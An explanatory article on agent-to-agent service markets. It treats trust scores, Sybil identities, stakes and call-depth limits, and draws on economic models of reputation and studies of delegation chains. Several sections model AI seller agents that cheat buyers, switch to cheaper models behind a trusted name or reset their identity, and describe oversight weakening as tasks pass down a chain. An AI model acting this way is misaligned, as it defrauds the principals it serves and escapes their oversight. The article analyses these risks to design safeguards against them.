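# Governing markets in which AI agents buy and sell services: trust scores and call-depth limits

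## How AI agents buy services from one another, and two ways to restrain them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over many steps and can call software tools, spend money or hire other agents. In an agent market, agents offer services that other agents choose and pay for. Most of the goods are small and digital, such as a batch of web data, some computing power, a security check on a piece of code or a finished piece of research. These markets took shape in 2025 and 2026, when payment companies and blockchain developers built ways for software to pay for a single web request without a person involved.

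An AI agent that buys from strangers has little information to help it choose a seller. A trust score addresses this by turning a seller's past conduct into a number that the buyer can check before dealing. The principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, also loses track of the work once the hired agent hires someone else. A call-depth limit addresses this by capping how many times agents may pass a task on.

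### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks her agent, A, for a report on the home battery market and lets it spend up to $20. A hires a research agent, B, to write the report for $6. B has no price data, so it buys forty queries from a third agent, C, at one cent each. The user is the principal, and A, B and C form a delegation chain, the sequence of agents through which the task passes. These prices are invented, but one cent is realistic because it was the median of the 66 million agent payments that Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected in *Anduin*.

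Agent A first has to find agent B, and two communication protocols matter here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an agent a standard way to reach tools, such as a search engine or the user's files. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers dealings between agents. B publishes an "AgentCard", a machine-readable description of what it offers. A reads the card, sends B the task and follows its progress through messages. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that both protocols specify how the parties communicate but leave the question of trust to whoever builds on top of them.

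An agent can use a card only if it knows where to find it, so sellers also list themselves in catalogues. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase runs one, the Bazaar, for sellers that accept x402, the payment protocol described below. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined the Bazaar in June 2026 and found 25,163 offers payable on Base, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that Coinbase incubated. Those offers led to only 811 distinct payees, and two mass-listing operations had produced 77% of all the listings. The researchers sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the offers, and about half (474) replied with a live demand for payment, meaning they were open for business.

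Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, doubt that central registries can scale. They propose that buyers advertise tasks and sellers bid for them. The two sides could negotiate the details in plain language before committing. Under this arrangement, A would post the battery report as a job and compare the offers.

Next, A must check that the B it is talking to is the same B whose record it looked up. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks, supplies three public registries for this purpose and went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. B's operator registers B in the Identity Registry, which issues a numbered token. The token points to a file that lists B's services and the addresses where other agents can reach them. The registry also records the wallet that receives B's payments. An entry shows that an account has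 continued over time, but it is not evidence of competence, because anyone may register. The token is also transferable, so an owner could sell a well-rated identity.

Payment works differently for the two sales, because one is worth six dollars and the other a cent. B pays C through x402, which lets software pay for a web request as part of the request itself. Beforehand, someone has loaded B's wallet with stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. The exchange then runs as follows:

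1. B sends C's server an ordinary web request for the data.
2. The server answers "402 Payment Required", a status code that had long lain dormant in the web's basic protocol, and attaches a price and payment terms.
3. B signs an authorisation for one cent and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, an intermediary that handles settlement, submits the signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
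5. C's server returns the data.

B doesn't open an account with C, fill in a card form or ask a person for approval. But because the payment clears before the data arrives, a dishonest seller, or one whose server has crashed, can keep the money and deliver nothing. *A402* (2026) aims to prevent this by tying payment to the execution of the service. B can absorb a one-cent loss and go to another seller next time.

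A may want more protection for the $6 report. ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard, provides escrow for jobs, in which a program holds A's money while a third-party evaluator checks the work. Ramji and colleagues note that evaluators' fees and minimum amounts, which can be a dollar, far exceed a typical one-cent payment. Escrow is therefore affordable between A and B but too expensive between B and C, so the smallest payments in the chain have the least protection.

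Finally, A can rate B in the second ERC-8004 registry, the Reputation Registry, and B can rate C. Each entry holds a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, such as uptime or success rate. A linked file can hold more, including optional proof that the reviewer paid for something. If a reviewer withdraws a rating, it stays visible but is marked as withdrawn. The registry blocks an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can open a second account and praise the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues found that many reviewers appeared to be doing something similar. The third registry, for validation, is meant for independent checks of the work itself, for example by a validator that repeats the job and has put up a deposit it can lose. This registry had no confirmed deployment on the three networks Xiong and colleagues studied when their observations ended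 in May 2026.

Each rating covers a single sale, and no entry in the registry describes the whole chain. If C sells B stale prices, the report is wrong and A marks down B, the only seller it dealt with. C's record suffers only if B notices the fault and bothers to report it.

### Reputation, trust and the trust score

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, distinguish reputation from trust, though everyday speech often treats them as the same. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is the private threshold that a particular buyer sets for a particular task. Suppose B has delivered two hundred reports with few complaints. The same record may be plenty for a $6 overview of home batteries but fall below the buyer's threshold for a report on which the user will stake her savings.

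A trust score is a number, computed from reputation or other evidence, that the buyer compares with its threshold when deciding whether to deal. The score can also determine how closely the buyer supervises the seller. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with low scores work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, and that agents with good records operate with little intervention. A high score would then be worth money to the seller because it would bring in customers and reduce inspection.

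Agent Exchange's *Trust Infrastructure for Agent-to-Agent Delegation*, a blog post from an open-source marketplace project, describes one way to compute a trust score. Every new seller starts at 0.3 with the label "unverified". Proving control of a web domain and passing a technical check of the seller's A2A address add 0.05 each. Each month in good standing adds 0.02, up to a total of 0.10. A newcomer that completes both checks and waits five months therefore reaches 0.5 without having sold anything. The next tier, "verified", requires that score, but also at least five contracts and a 70% success rate.

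Completed work then changes the trust score. A success counts as 1.0, a partial success as 0.7, a failure with an outside cause as 0.5, and a failure caused by the seller as 0. The ten most recent contracts have four times the influence of the 51st to 100th most recent. Each unresolved dispute lowers the score by 0.10, which gives both sides a reason to settle quickly.

When sellers bid for a job, trust makes up 30% of each seller's total score and price another 30%. The rest comes from the seller's stated confidence, its quality history and its record of meeting service terms. If each component runs from 0 to 1, an established seller with a trust score of 0.7 leads a newcomer at 0.3 by 0.12 points. To make up that gap on price, the newcomer must score 0.4 higher on the price component, and it has no quality history to help it. The project's developers intend this because they want sellers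 to earn their way up, but it also keeps a good newcomer out of work for a while. The developers chose all these numbers themselves and tried them out in a demonstration with three agents bidding to review a legal contract. The scheme illustrates how a trust score works, but it is not evidence that one protects buyers.

Buyers need trust scores because anyone can list a service in an open market and describe it however they like. Human customers rely on brands, reviews and the courts, but Ramji and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent cannot use these efficiently. Services also multiply faster than reviewers can vet them by hand. A credential can show a buyer who stands behind a seller, but not whether the seller can write a decent report. Counting a seller's past customers is unreliable because an operator can open many accounts, have them pay one another and appear popular for the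 price of the network fees. Accounts that one party runs but presents as independent participants are called Sybil identities. They threaten any score that draws on ratings or sales, so the worth of a trust score depends heavily on how much it costs to fake the evidence behind it.

### Call depth and what the principal can see

In Agent Exchange, the buyer and seller communicate directly during the work, and the marketplace is not involved again until the seller reports completion. If A hired B through such a marketplace and B bought its data from C elsewhere, C would not be included in the calculation, however much the report depended on that data. A trust score for B covers C only indirectly, through the quality of what B delivers.

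A call-depth limit blocks any handover of a task beyond a set depth. Each handover from one agent to the next is a hop, and an agent's call depth is the number of hops between it and the principal's own agent. A is at depth 0, B at depth 1 and C at depth 2. Under a limit of 2, the purchase goes through as described. Under a limit of 1, A may hire B but B may not hire C. B then has to find the prices itself, turn the job down, or ask A to buy the data directly from C, which would put C at depth 1.

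The rule does not limit fan-out, the number of agents that one agent hires directly. Under a limit of 1, A could still hire fifty research agents at once. C adds a hop to the count if it is an agent that plans its own work and might hire others. If C is a plain database behind a payment page, B has used a tool and the chain ends at depth 1. B may have trouble telling the two apart, since each returns a price and then some data.

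Call depth is worth limiting because oversight weakens along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues consider three agents, where A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C. Unless A also contracts with C, it has no right to inspect C's work. B may prefer to keep C hidden from A, and the three may use different monitoring systems or have agreed on different levels of scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that B monitor C, then send A a cryptographically signed summary of how C performed. In effect, A then supervises B's ability to supervise C. This works only as far as A can rely on B's checking, so they propose that an outside body certify it. With a fourth agent, the user would be relying on a summary of a summary.

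Honest agents can fail this way too. Organisation theorists use "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues fear that AI agents have a wide one, because they tend to comply with anything that does not trigger a safety filter. In the battery example, A might ask B only about "the battery market", B might then ask for lithium-ion prices, and C might sell it figures for electric cars. Each agent has done what it was told, but the user gets a report on the wrong product. A longer chain gives small misreadings like these more chances to be passed on.

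Another proposed restraint, attenuation, is easy to confuse with a depth limit. Under attenuation, an agent may pass on no more authority than it received, and should pass on only what the subtask needs. For example, A can read the user's email and spend $20, B receives a $6 job and no access to the email, and C sees only the queries. Attenuation reduces the harm an agent far down the chain can do, and a depth limit keeps that agent out of the chain, but neither helps A judge whether B is good at its job.

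### How much of this market exists

Agents that shop for people are a separate business from agents that sell to other agents, although news reports often call both "agentic commerce". In November 2026, Christian Rau, Mastercard's senior vice president for digital assets and blockchain, distinguished two flows of payments, one from consumers to merchants and one between agents for frequent, very small transactions (EconoTimes, *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Personal assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots belong to the first flow. They buy from retailers, and Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard's Agent Pay service also lets such assistants settle parking tickets. A shop or a city office is an identifiable party that the user can complain to. In the second flow, as *A402* observes, the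 agents may have no legal identity and may never have dealt with each other. The battery report is an example of the second flow, which is also where most of the problems that trust scores and depth limits are meant to solve arise.

Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, over 87% of them for less than ten cents. Much of that traffic is probably not trade between independent parties, since Ling and colleagues traced about 85% of a similar total to self-payments, closed loops and clusters of linked wallets. Large companies have nonetheless committed to the protocol. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google were among the 40 founding members of an x402 foundation that started in July 2026 under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

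On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched OKX.AI, a marketplace where AI agents hire and pay one another. It builds on OKX's earlier work on wallets, stablecoin payments and lasting identities for agents. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) describes the intended customers as crypto developers who build AI applications and people who run a business alone and want to automate parts of it. An OKX executive thought agentic commerce could be a trillion-dollar market within five years, though OKX has a commercial interest in that forecast.

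Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, its service for payments between agents, on 10 June. According to Mastercard (2026), the service gives each agent a credential, enforces the spending limits that an organisation sets, connects verified participants and guarantees settlement by card, bank account or stablecoin. Roberts describes the company's October demonstration of the service, in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The agent buys images, music and a script as well as the advertising space. The tool runs on x402.

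Mastercard's launch announcement gives a similar example, in which a florist's agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. The announcement refers to a "chain of transactions", but in the terms used above this is fan-out. One agent makes every purchase, so each seller is at depth 1, and a call-depth limit of 1 would allow the whole order. The granola campaign also appears to be fan-out, but the buyer can't tell from its side of the transaction whether the seller of the script wrote it or hired another agent to write it.

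To restrain agents, these commercial services advertise a cap on spending. Amazon Web Services has also added budget and time controls to its payment service for agents, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). A cap is simple to enforce and limits the principal's direct loss, so the user with the battery report cannot lose more than her $20 in payments. She can still lose more by acting on a bad report, and the cap does not help her agent choose B or find out who else worked on the report.

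## Theory: when a trust score keeps a seller honest

A trust score can give agent B a reason to do good work, which a spending cap does not, if B expects a good score to bring in business later. Decades before software agents began to trade, economists worked out how strong that expectation has to be, and the newer models build on their answer.

### A good name as future income

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. In their model, buyers can't judge quality until they have paid, but they talk to one another at no cost. A seller that passes off poor work as good therefore loses every later sale that depends on trust.

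Even this perfect sharing of information among buyers is not enough to keep a seller honest, because competition pushes the price of good work down to what it costs to produce. An honest seller then has no profit on future sales to lose, so it does better to cheat once and leave. Buyers who foresee this pay only for the lowest quality, which they can check in advance, and good work disappears from the market. A seller gains from staying honest only if the price stays above cost and the present value of its future margins exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

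Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, calculated the margin:

price = cost of good work + r × (cost of good work − cost of the poorest work on sale)

Here r is the interest rate over the time from one sale to the next. Suppose a decent battery report costs B $4 to produce, a worthless one costs $1, and r is 1%. The price must then be at least $4.03. A seller that cheats loses the three-cent profit on every later sale, and at 1% interest those lost profits are worth exactly the $3 that B saves by delivering a worthless report.

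In Shapiro's model, a newcomer must sell its first good report for $1, the price of a poor one. If newcomers could charge more, frauds would enter the market, sell one poor report at the higher price and leave. An honest newcomer loses $3 on that first sale and recovers it through a three-cent margin on each later sale, so the margin is a return on the cost of building a reputation.

The margin grows when buyers miss bad work or notice it late. If they recognise only one worthless report in ten, the margin rises from three cents to thirty. It rises by about as much if they recognise every worthless report, but only after ten more sales. Agents that sell thousands of times a day have a very small r, which favours honesty. But a buyer may take a long time to find out that a report used stale prices, or may never find out.

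### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a seller that has cheated cannot return to the same trade under a new name. Sellers on the internet usually can, and *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the consequences.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each sees only the other's current pseudonym and its history. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Cooperation lasts when names are permanent, because everyone can punish a player who misbehaved in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new one and look exactly like a newcomer.

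A group can deter cheating and survive mistakes if established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers put up with it. A player who takes a new name is then treated as a newcomer again, so players look after the name they have. Threatening to end all cooperation after a single offence would also deter cheats, but one mistaken keystroke, or one player who enjoys wrecking things, would end cooperation for everyone.

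When 10% of players leave each round, the dues also leave the group earning about 5% less than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Established players must be enough better off than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and starting over, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. So if sellers can easily replace their names, a marketplace will treat honest newcomers somewhat unfairly no matter how it computes its scores.

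New sellers at Agent Exchange lose bids because they start with a low score, which is a form of dues. But part of the score depends on how long a seller has been registered. An operator that registers a dozen sellers on the same day can let them all age together, so the wait deters it much less than it deters an honest newcomer with one name.

An entry fee is a more direct form of dues, but a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a fee matters one hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. Cheating a cooperator gains a player 1, so the fee has to be about 100 to deter a wealthy player from cheating and then paying it again. A poor player who expects to earn about 10 over a lifetime will not join at that price.

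They preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary issues each person one pseudonym per marketplace, using a cryptographic blind signature so that the intermediary can't learn which pseudonym it has certified. People may still trade under an ordinary name, but others will then distrust them. In an agent market, the identifier would have to belong to the person or company behind the agent, because operators can copy software at will.

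Someone still has to check that each person gets only one identity. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which introduced the term, showed why strangers can't do this on their own. The paper covers networks that keep copies of a file on several computers for safety. This fails if one owner is posing as all of the computers. Without an authority to vouch for identities, a computer can confirm that two strangers are separate only by giving them more work than one could do alone, such as solving many puzzles at once. A party with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. If the tests aren't simultaneous, it can take them one after another and pass as any number.

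Vouching makes the problem worse. If the network accepts anyone whom five existing members recommend, a cheat with five accepted identities can recommend as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that only a central authority can prevent this in a large network, although that authority may be unobtrusive, such as the body that allocates internet addresses.

Ratings are a kind of vouching, so this applies to trust scores too. An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that Sybil identities can inflate an agent's reputation, and leaves it to others to build systems that judge the reviewers. A seller can use Sybil identities to manufacture a good record, as well as resetting its identity to escape a bad one. How much a fake rating costs in practice has to be measured.

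### A seller that can cash in its score

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) apply the theory of identity reset to markets of AI agents. They leave fake ratings aside and study when an agent will abandon a real reputation.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the seller's standing. F is its score, and M, for maturity, measures how much recent evidence supports that score. The value that buyers entrust to the seller in one period, v(F, M), depends on both. It rises with each number and is zero if either is zero, because buyers avoid a seller with no history, even if its score is perfect, and a seller with a long history of terrible work. The same increase in score also brings in more business when M is higher.

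In each period the seller either works honestly or cheats. An honest seller earns a fee f on each dollar entrusted to it. It may also have to deposit a stake of κS per dollar, which costs it a for each dollar staked because the money could be earning something elsewhere. Finally, it pays c(q) to deliver work of quality q:

honest income = f·v − a·κS·v − c(q)

A cheat takes a share θ of the entrusted value instead of the fee. It forfeits the stake and pays κR to get back into business:

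cheating income = θ·v − κS·v − κR

Subtract the first line from the second. The term c(q) can be left out, because a cheat saves that cost and including it would only strengthen the case for cheating. Cheating is then certain to win the current period whenever

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)] · v > κR

The bracketed term is the net gain from cheating on each dollar. The stake counts for slightly less than its full amount because an honest seller also pays to keep it locked up.

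Suppose a cheat can take 80% of what buyers entrust to it (θ = 0.8), the honest fee is 5% (f = 0.05), re-entry costs $2 and there is no stake. The bracket is 0.75, so cheating earns more than honest work in that period once the entrusted value exceeds $2.67. On the $6 battery report, B would make $2.80 by cheating and 30 cents by working, before subtracting the cost of the work. Agent C, which sells data at a cent per query, would need 267 paid orders in hand before cheating earned more.

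If B deposits half the entrusted value and the deposit costs it nothing (κS = 0.5, a = 0), the bracket falls to 0.25 and the threshold rises to $8. If B then cheats on the $6 report, it takes $4.80, forfeits its $3 deposit and pays $2 to return, so it loses 20 cents.

### What future income adds

A seller that cheats also gives up later fees. Gatta and colleagues discount these by a factor β per period, so with β = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Their formula is simplest in the limiting case where one period's work hardly changes the seller's standing. An honest seller then earns the same income every period, and with no stake, its fees are worth f·v/(1 − β) today.

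The table shows the entrusted value above which a seller profits from cheating, calculated from the formula with the same invented prices. It assumes the seller would attract almost no business under a new identity.

| How the seller values next period | No stake | Costless stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $2.67 | $8.00 |
| At 90% of this period | $6.67 | never |
| At 95% of this period | never | never |

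In the middle row, without a stake, only the seller with more business cheats. More business makes staying honest more valuable because it brings more future fees, but it also raises the amount the seller can take today. If θ is larger than f/(1 − β), the amount the seller can take grows faster than the value of future fees, so temptation rises with the score. At β = 0.9, future fees are worth 50 cents for each dollar entrusted, while a cheat can take 80 cents. At β = 0.95, the fees are worth a full dollar, so a higher score gives the seller more reason to stay honest.

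Tomašev and colleagues would use trust scores in the usual way, supervising agents with good records less closely. When the temptation to cheat rises with the score, as in the first case, this relaxes checks on the sellers with the most to gain from one large fraud.

Small sellers can gain from cheating when a new identity is cheap and buyers readily give newcomers business. Suppose β = 0.95, the row where nobody cheats, but re-entry is free and each new identity gets $1 of business straight away. A seller can now cheat, change its name and cheat again, making 80 cents every period where honest work would earn five. By the same formula, every seller entrusted with less than $76 a period does better this way. The cycle stops being worthwhile if re-entry costs more than 75 cents, or if newcomers get almost no business, which is what Friedman and Resnick's dues achieve.

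Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer for 300 values of F and 300 of M, with θ set at 0.7 and f at 0.06. They measured the share of combinations in which cheating was the better choice. That share generally fell as the stake rose and as sellers became more patient. It doesn't predict how many real sellers would cheat, because the researchers chose the settings and real sellers aren't spread evenly across these combinations.

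The simple formula closely matched the full solution when the latest period counted for 0.1% of the seller's standing. At weights of 1%, 10% and 20%, the gap between them grew steadily, and temptation began to rise with the score for some sellers and fall for others. The rule about θ and f/(1 − β) is therefore reliable only for scores that change slowly.

The simulations also compared sellers that kept their name and received a bad rating after a fraud with sellers that had to start again with F and M both at 0.01. Cheating was generally the better choice in fewer cases when the seller had to start again. A bad rating barely lowers a slow-moving score, so starting again can be the harsher penalty, even though the older papers worried about identity reset as a loophole. If the latest period has a weight of 1%, a seller with a score of 0.95 that cheats drops to about 0.94 and keeps its long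 record. A plain average of ratings, which the early draft of ERC-8004 offers as a summary, behaves in much the same way. One zero after two hundred perfect ratings lowers the average from 100 to 99.5.

A seller that can either keep its old name or start over under a new one will choose whichever costs it less. The cost of starting over therefore deters cheating only if the old name has become useless, for instance because the marketplace marks a proven fraud permanently instead of averaging it into the seller's score. Making the score react faster also hurts a cheat more, but it lets a new identity build a good score sooner.

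### Whether buyers notice, and who is behind the name

In the model, cheating always damages the seller's standing or forces it to start again. If buyers instead catch only one fraud in ten, and the seller loses its stake and pays for re-entry only when caught, the threshold in the one-period example with a stake of 0.5 drops from $8 to 29 cents. A stake deters little when most fraud goes undetected, so for goods like research reports, better checking may achieve more than a larger deposit.

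The model also gives each seller a single score for work that it does itself. When seller B delegates to seller C, B's score also reflects C's work. Gatta and colleagues don't model a second tier of sellers, so their results can't show whether scoring B keeps C honest.

A seller is more patient, with β closer to 1, when customers arrive more often and when it expects to stay in the market longer. A 10% chance of closing down after each period has about the same effect as β = 0.9, which is low enough for cheating to reappear in the table. An operator that knows it will retire an agent next month has even less to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler assumed that sellers maximise wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake, but experiments are needed to show whether AI sellers behave this way.

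A departing seller might stay honest if it could sell its name. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modelled firms whose only asset is their name. If buyers can't see when a firm changes hands, a market for names always arises, but there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. In a follow-up, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, he found that owners keep working hard until the end of their careers because they can sell a good name. If sales become public, the market can collapse, removing some of that incentive. But Filipovich (2000) showed that, in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names brings no improvement and can make matters worse.

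The battery example shows how a dishonest owner can acquire a trusted name. With a 5% fee and β = 0.9, a name that attracts $100 of business a period is worth at most $50 to an honest successor. Someone who plans to cheat once and disappear can take $80, and so can outbid the honest successor.

ERC-8004 permits this trade, but the blockchain records the transfer, so a careful buyer could discount ratings from before the sale. According to RNWY, a website that documents the standard, a transfer also clears the agent's registered payment wallet, and the new owner has to verify a new one. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would block transfers altogether. None of these measures obviously helps if the seller hands over the private key to its account, or sells the company that holds the account, because the token itself is not transferred.

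An agent can also change without any sale. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can update the file that describes the agent, or replace the model that answers at the listed address without changing the file, and the identity and its ratings stay the same. Suppose B earned its score with an expensive model and its operator then switches to a cheap one. This is the quality cut that Shapiro analysed, and the operator keeps the savings until the ratings reflect the change. After an honest upgrade, too, the old ratings describe a model that no longer does the work. The standard allows for secure hardware that certifies which code is running, which could expose a switch if buyers insisted on it.

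### What a stake adds and what it costs

A stake can restrain sellers who don't care about future business, such as newcomers, sellers about to close and sellers ready to change their names. Friedman and Resnick mention the idea in a footnote and call it a bond. A bond burdens honest sellers less than an entry fee because they get it back, but some authority has to decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback because internet users often distrust such authorities.

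ERC-8004 leaves penalties to whoever runs the checks. A developer's post in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread describes how a project called AgentChain handles them. The client puts the payment in escrow, and the worker locks up collateral and submits a result. Anyone may dispute the result during a set period. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for four billion steps, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This works for a calculation that gives the same answer every time, but not for a research report, because two honest agents could write quite different reports on home batteries and no single step would prove either of them wrong.

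The deposit costs honest sellers money too. If staked money costs 4 cents per dollar per period, B's $3 deposit on the $6 report takes 12 cents of its 30-cent fee. The one-period threshold falls from $8 to $7.41 because honest work now pays less. Gatta and colleagues point out that the cost is high for stablecoins, which the seller could otherwise lend, and lower if the marketplace pays interest on the deposit.

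When that cost is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for a seller with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues proved that, in the limiting case of very slow scores, this never makes an honest seller cheat as long as a is smaller than the fee f. They left open what happens when the cost of the stake uses up the whole fee.

They also found that, among sellers that always stay honest, a larger stake never improves the work and may worsen it, because each new customer is worth less to the seller and it spends less on winning them. A higher score has a similar effect, since a further improvement brings in less extra business. A longer record, by contrast, encourages effort, because buyers respond more to a good score when more evidence supports it.

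Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating. Their one-period formula gives a cautious figure because it ignores future income. In the battery example, if B never handles more than $10 at a time, a costless stake of 55 cents on the dollar removes the temptation to cheat. At $100, the stake rises to 73 cents on the dollar, so B would have to lock up $73, and a good seller without that much capital couldn't take the work.

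To set the stake, a marketplace would need to know how much a cheating seller can take, how patient its sellers are and what a fresh start costs them. Gatta and colleagues chose values for all three and left combining the model with data from real agent markets to later work.

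## Theory: what a call-depth limit does and does not bound

Agent B's trust score reveals little about the agents that B hires, so a market may also limit call depth. Delegation increases the number of agents at work, the loss of the principal's intent, and the chance that some agent does something harmful. A depth limit affects each of these differently.

### The number of agents

If every agent hires f others until the chain reaches depth d, the total number of agents is

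1 + f + f² + … + f^d

If each agent hires three others, a call-depth limit of 3 allows 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. A limit of 5 allows 364, because the two extra levels add 81 and 243. Even a limit of 2 allows 10,101 agents if each one hires a hundred. A limit of 9 would forbid a single chain of ten hops, though it contains only 11 agents.

A depth limit therefore has to come with a limit on fan-out or on the total budget. Capping fan-out is crude, because an operator that lets each agent hire up to ten helpers, three hops deep, must accept a worst case of 1,111 agents even if most jobs need five. A total budget can be set without guessing the shape of the tree. If every hired agent costs at least one cent and no agent can promise the same dollar twice, the user's $20 pays for at most 2,000 hired agents in any arrangement. The budget doesn't limit how many more agents B's operator hires with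 its own money.

Banning delegation below the first level would avoid deep trees, but it would also limit how many agents' work one agent can draw on. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove that an agent able to read everything its helpers produce can do at least as well as one that sees only summaries. Real agents can't read everything, because a language model takes in a limited amount of text at once. Suppose A has room for fifty reports. With one layer of helpers, which is all a limit of 1 allows, it can draw on fifty researchers. With a layer of fifty coordinators in between, it could draw on 2,500.

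### The loss of intent

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for what happens to the principal's wishes along a chain. If each hop has a chance ε of losing the intent, the task survives one hop with probability 1 − ε and k hops with probability (1 − ε)^k. The loss is then

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 3%, the loss is 5.9% after two hops, 14.1% after five and 26.3% after ten. The formula doesn't include fan-out, so a depth limit directly bounds the loss along any one path through the tree. The right limit depends heavily on ε. To keep the loss under 10%, a principal could allow up to three hops if ε is 3%, up to ten if it is 1%, and none if it is above 10%.

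Darapaneni and colleagues call this a conceptual model, chose the 3% for illustration, and leave open how such losses build up in real chains. They also assume that an AI agent has no interests of its own. In their model, intent is lost because no instruction covers everything the principal wants and because the agent acts on information the principal never sees. In an agent market, B's operator does have interests, so a realistic ε would also have to include deliberate corner-cutting.

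The formula also assumes that hops fail independently. If all five agents run on the same model and would misread the same phrase, either every hop fails or none does, and the loss stays at 3% however long the chain is. If failures never coincide, the loss over five hops is 15%. As long as each hop fails 3% of the time, the true figure must lie between those two, so assuming independence gives an answer close to the worst case. A more serious problem is that ε may not stay constant. Agents may be more likely to misread a vague brief than a clear one, in which case the loss grows faster than the formula predicts.

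Checking has the opposite effect. If someone catches and repairs four out of five misreadings at each hop, ε falls from 3% to 0.6%, and five hops lose about 3%, the same as one unchecked hop. But the checker needs something reliable to compare the work with. If B misunderstood A and checks C's work against that misunderstanding, it will approve the wrong product. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want at least one agent in the chain to verify against an independent source.

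### The answer on its way back

Work also loses something as it returns up the chain. Liu and colleagues model an agent that answers a yes-or-no question and others that merely relay the answer. They measure accuracy as an edge over a coin toss, where 0 is pure chance and 1 is certainty. Each relay multiplies that edge by a reliability γ, so after L relays

remaining edge = γ^L × original edge

Suppose C is right 90% of the time about whether battery prices are falling, which is an edge of 0.8, and each relay reverses the answer 3% of the time, which makes γ 0.94. After five relays the answer is right 79% of the time, and after ten, 72%. As more relays are added, its accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing at random.

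This result holds only if no new evidence enters the chain. An agent that looks something up, runs a test or checks a claim can add more information than the handover loses. In the battery example, C has price data that neither A nor B has, so the hop to C may well improve the report.

Agents can also recover accuracy by answering the same question separately. In another of Liu and colleagues' models, groups of three agents vote, and each group's majority answer passes up to the next layer as one of three votes there. With γ at 0.94 and independent errors, each layer multiplies a small edge by 1.41, so accuracy rises with depth, up to a ceiling. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier drops to 0.99 and the edge shrinks with every layer. The benefit of extra depth therefore depends on how different the agents are, and hiring three sellers that all run on the same model may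 improve accuracy very little.

Most delegation divides a job instead of duplicating it, and He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models that case. Agents at the bottom of a tree discover N findings, such as facts or test results, and each layer summarises what it receives. If the tree has k layers of agents, which corresponds to a call depth of k − 1, the expected number of findings in the final answer is

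C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

Here C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary, and μ is the chance that an agent's brief to another leads to the work it asked for. The exponent δ measures crowding, since an agent given more material uses a smaller share of it. The crowding term is the same for every arrangement of agents, so splitting the work into smaller portions does not reduce the loss from crowding, and each additional layer multiplies the result by C × μ.

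From records of research agents and multi-agent systems, He estimates C at 0.571 and μ at 0.939. At those values, one layer of hired agents delivers 54% of the findings that a lone agent would, and two layers deliver 29%. These losses are far larger than 3% a hop, partly because He counts every finding that drops out, including those the agent had no use for. The share of briefs that go off target, 1 − μ, is a closer match for ε. It is about one in sixteen, and at that rate five hops would lose 27% of the intent, nearly twice the loss in the illustration.

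That estimate relies on the compound formula. He tested the formula on 1,012 records from five multi-agent systems by checking whether failures became more common as handovers increased. The evidence that they did was clear in one system and weak in a second, and the other three had too little variation to tell. Troubled runs also tend to produce extra handovers, and a badly briefed agent often still returns something useful. He therefore treats the resulting penalty as an upper bound.

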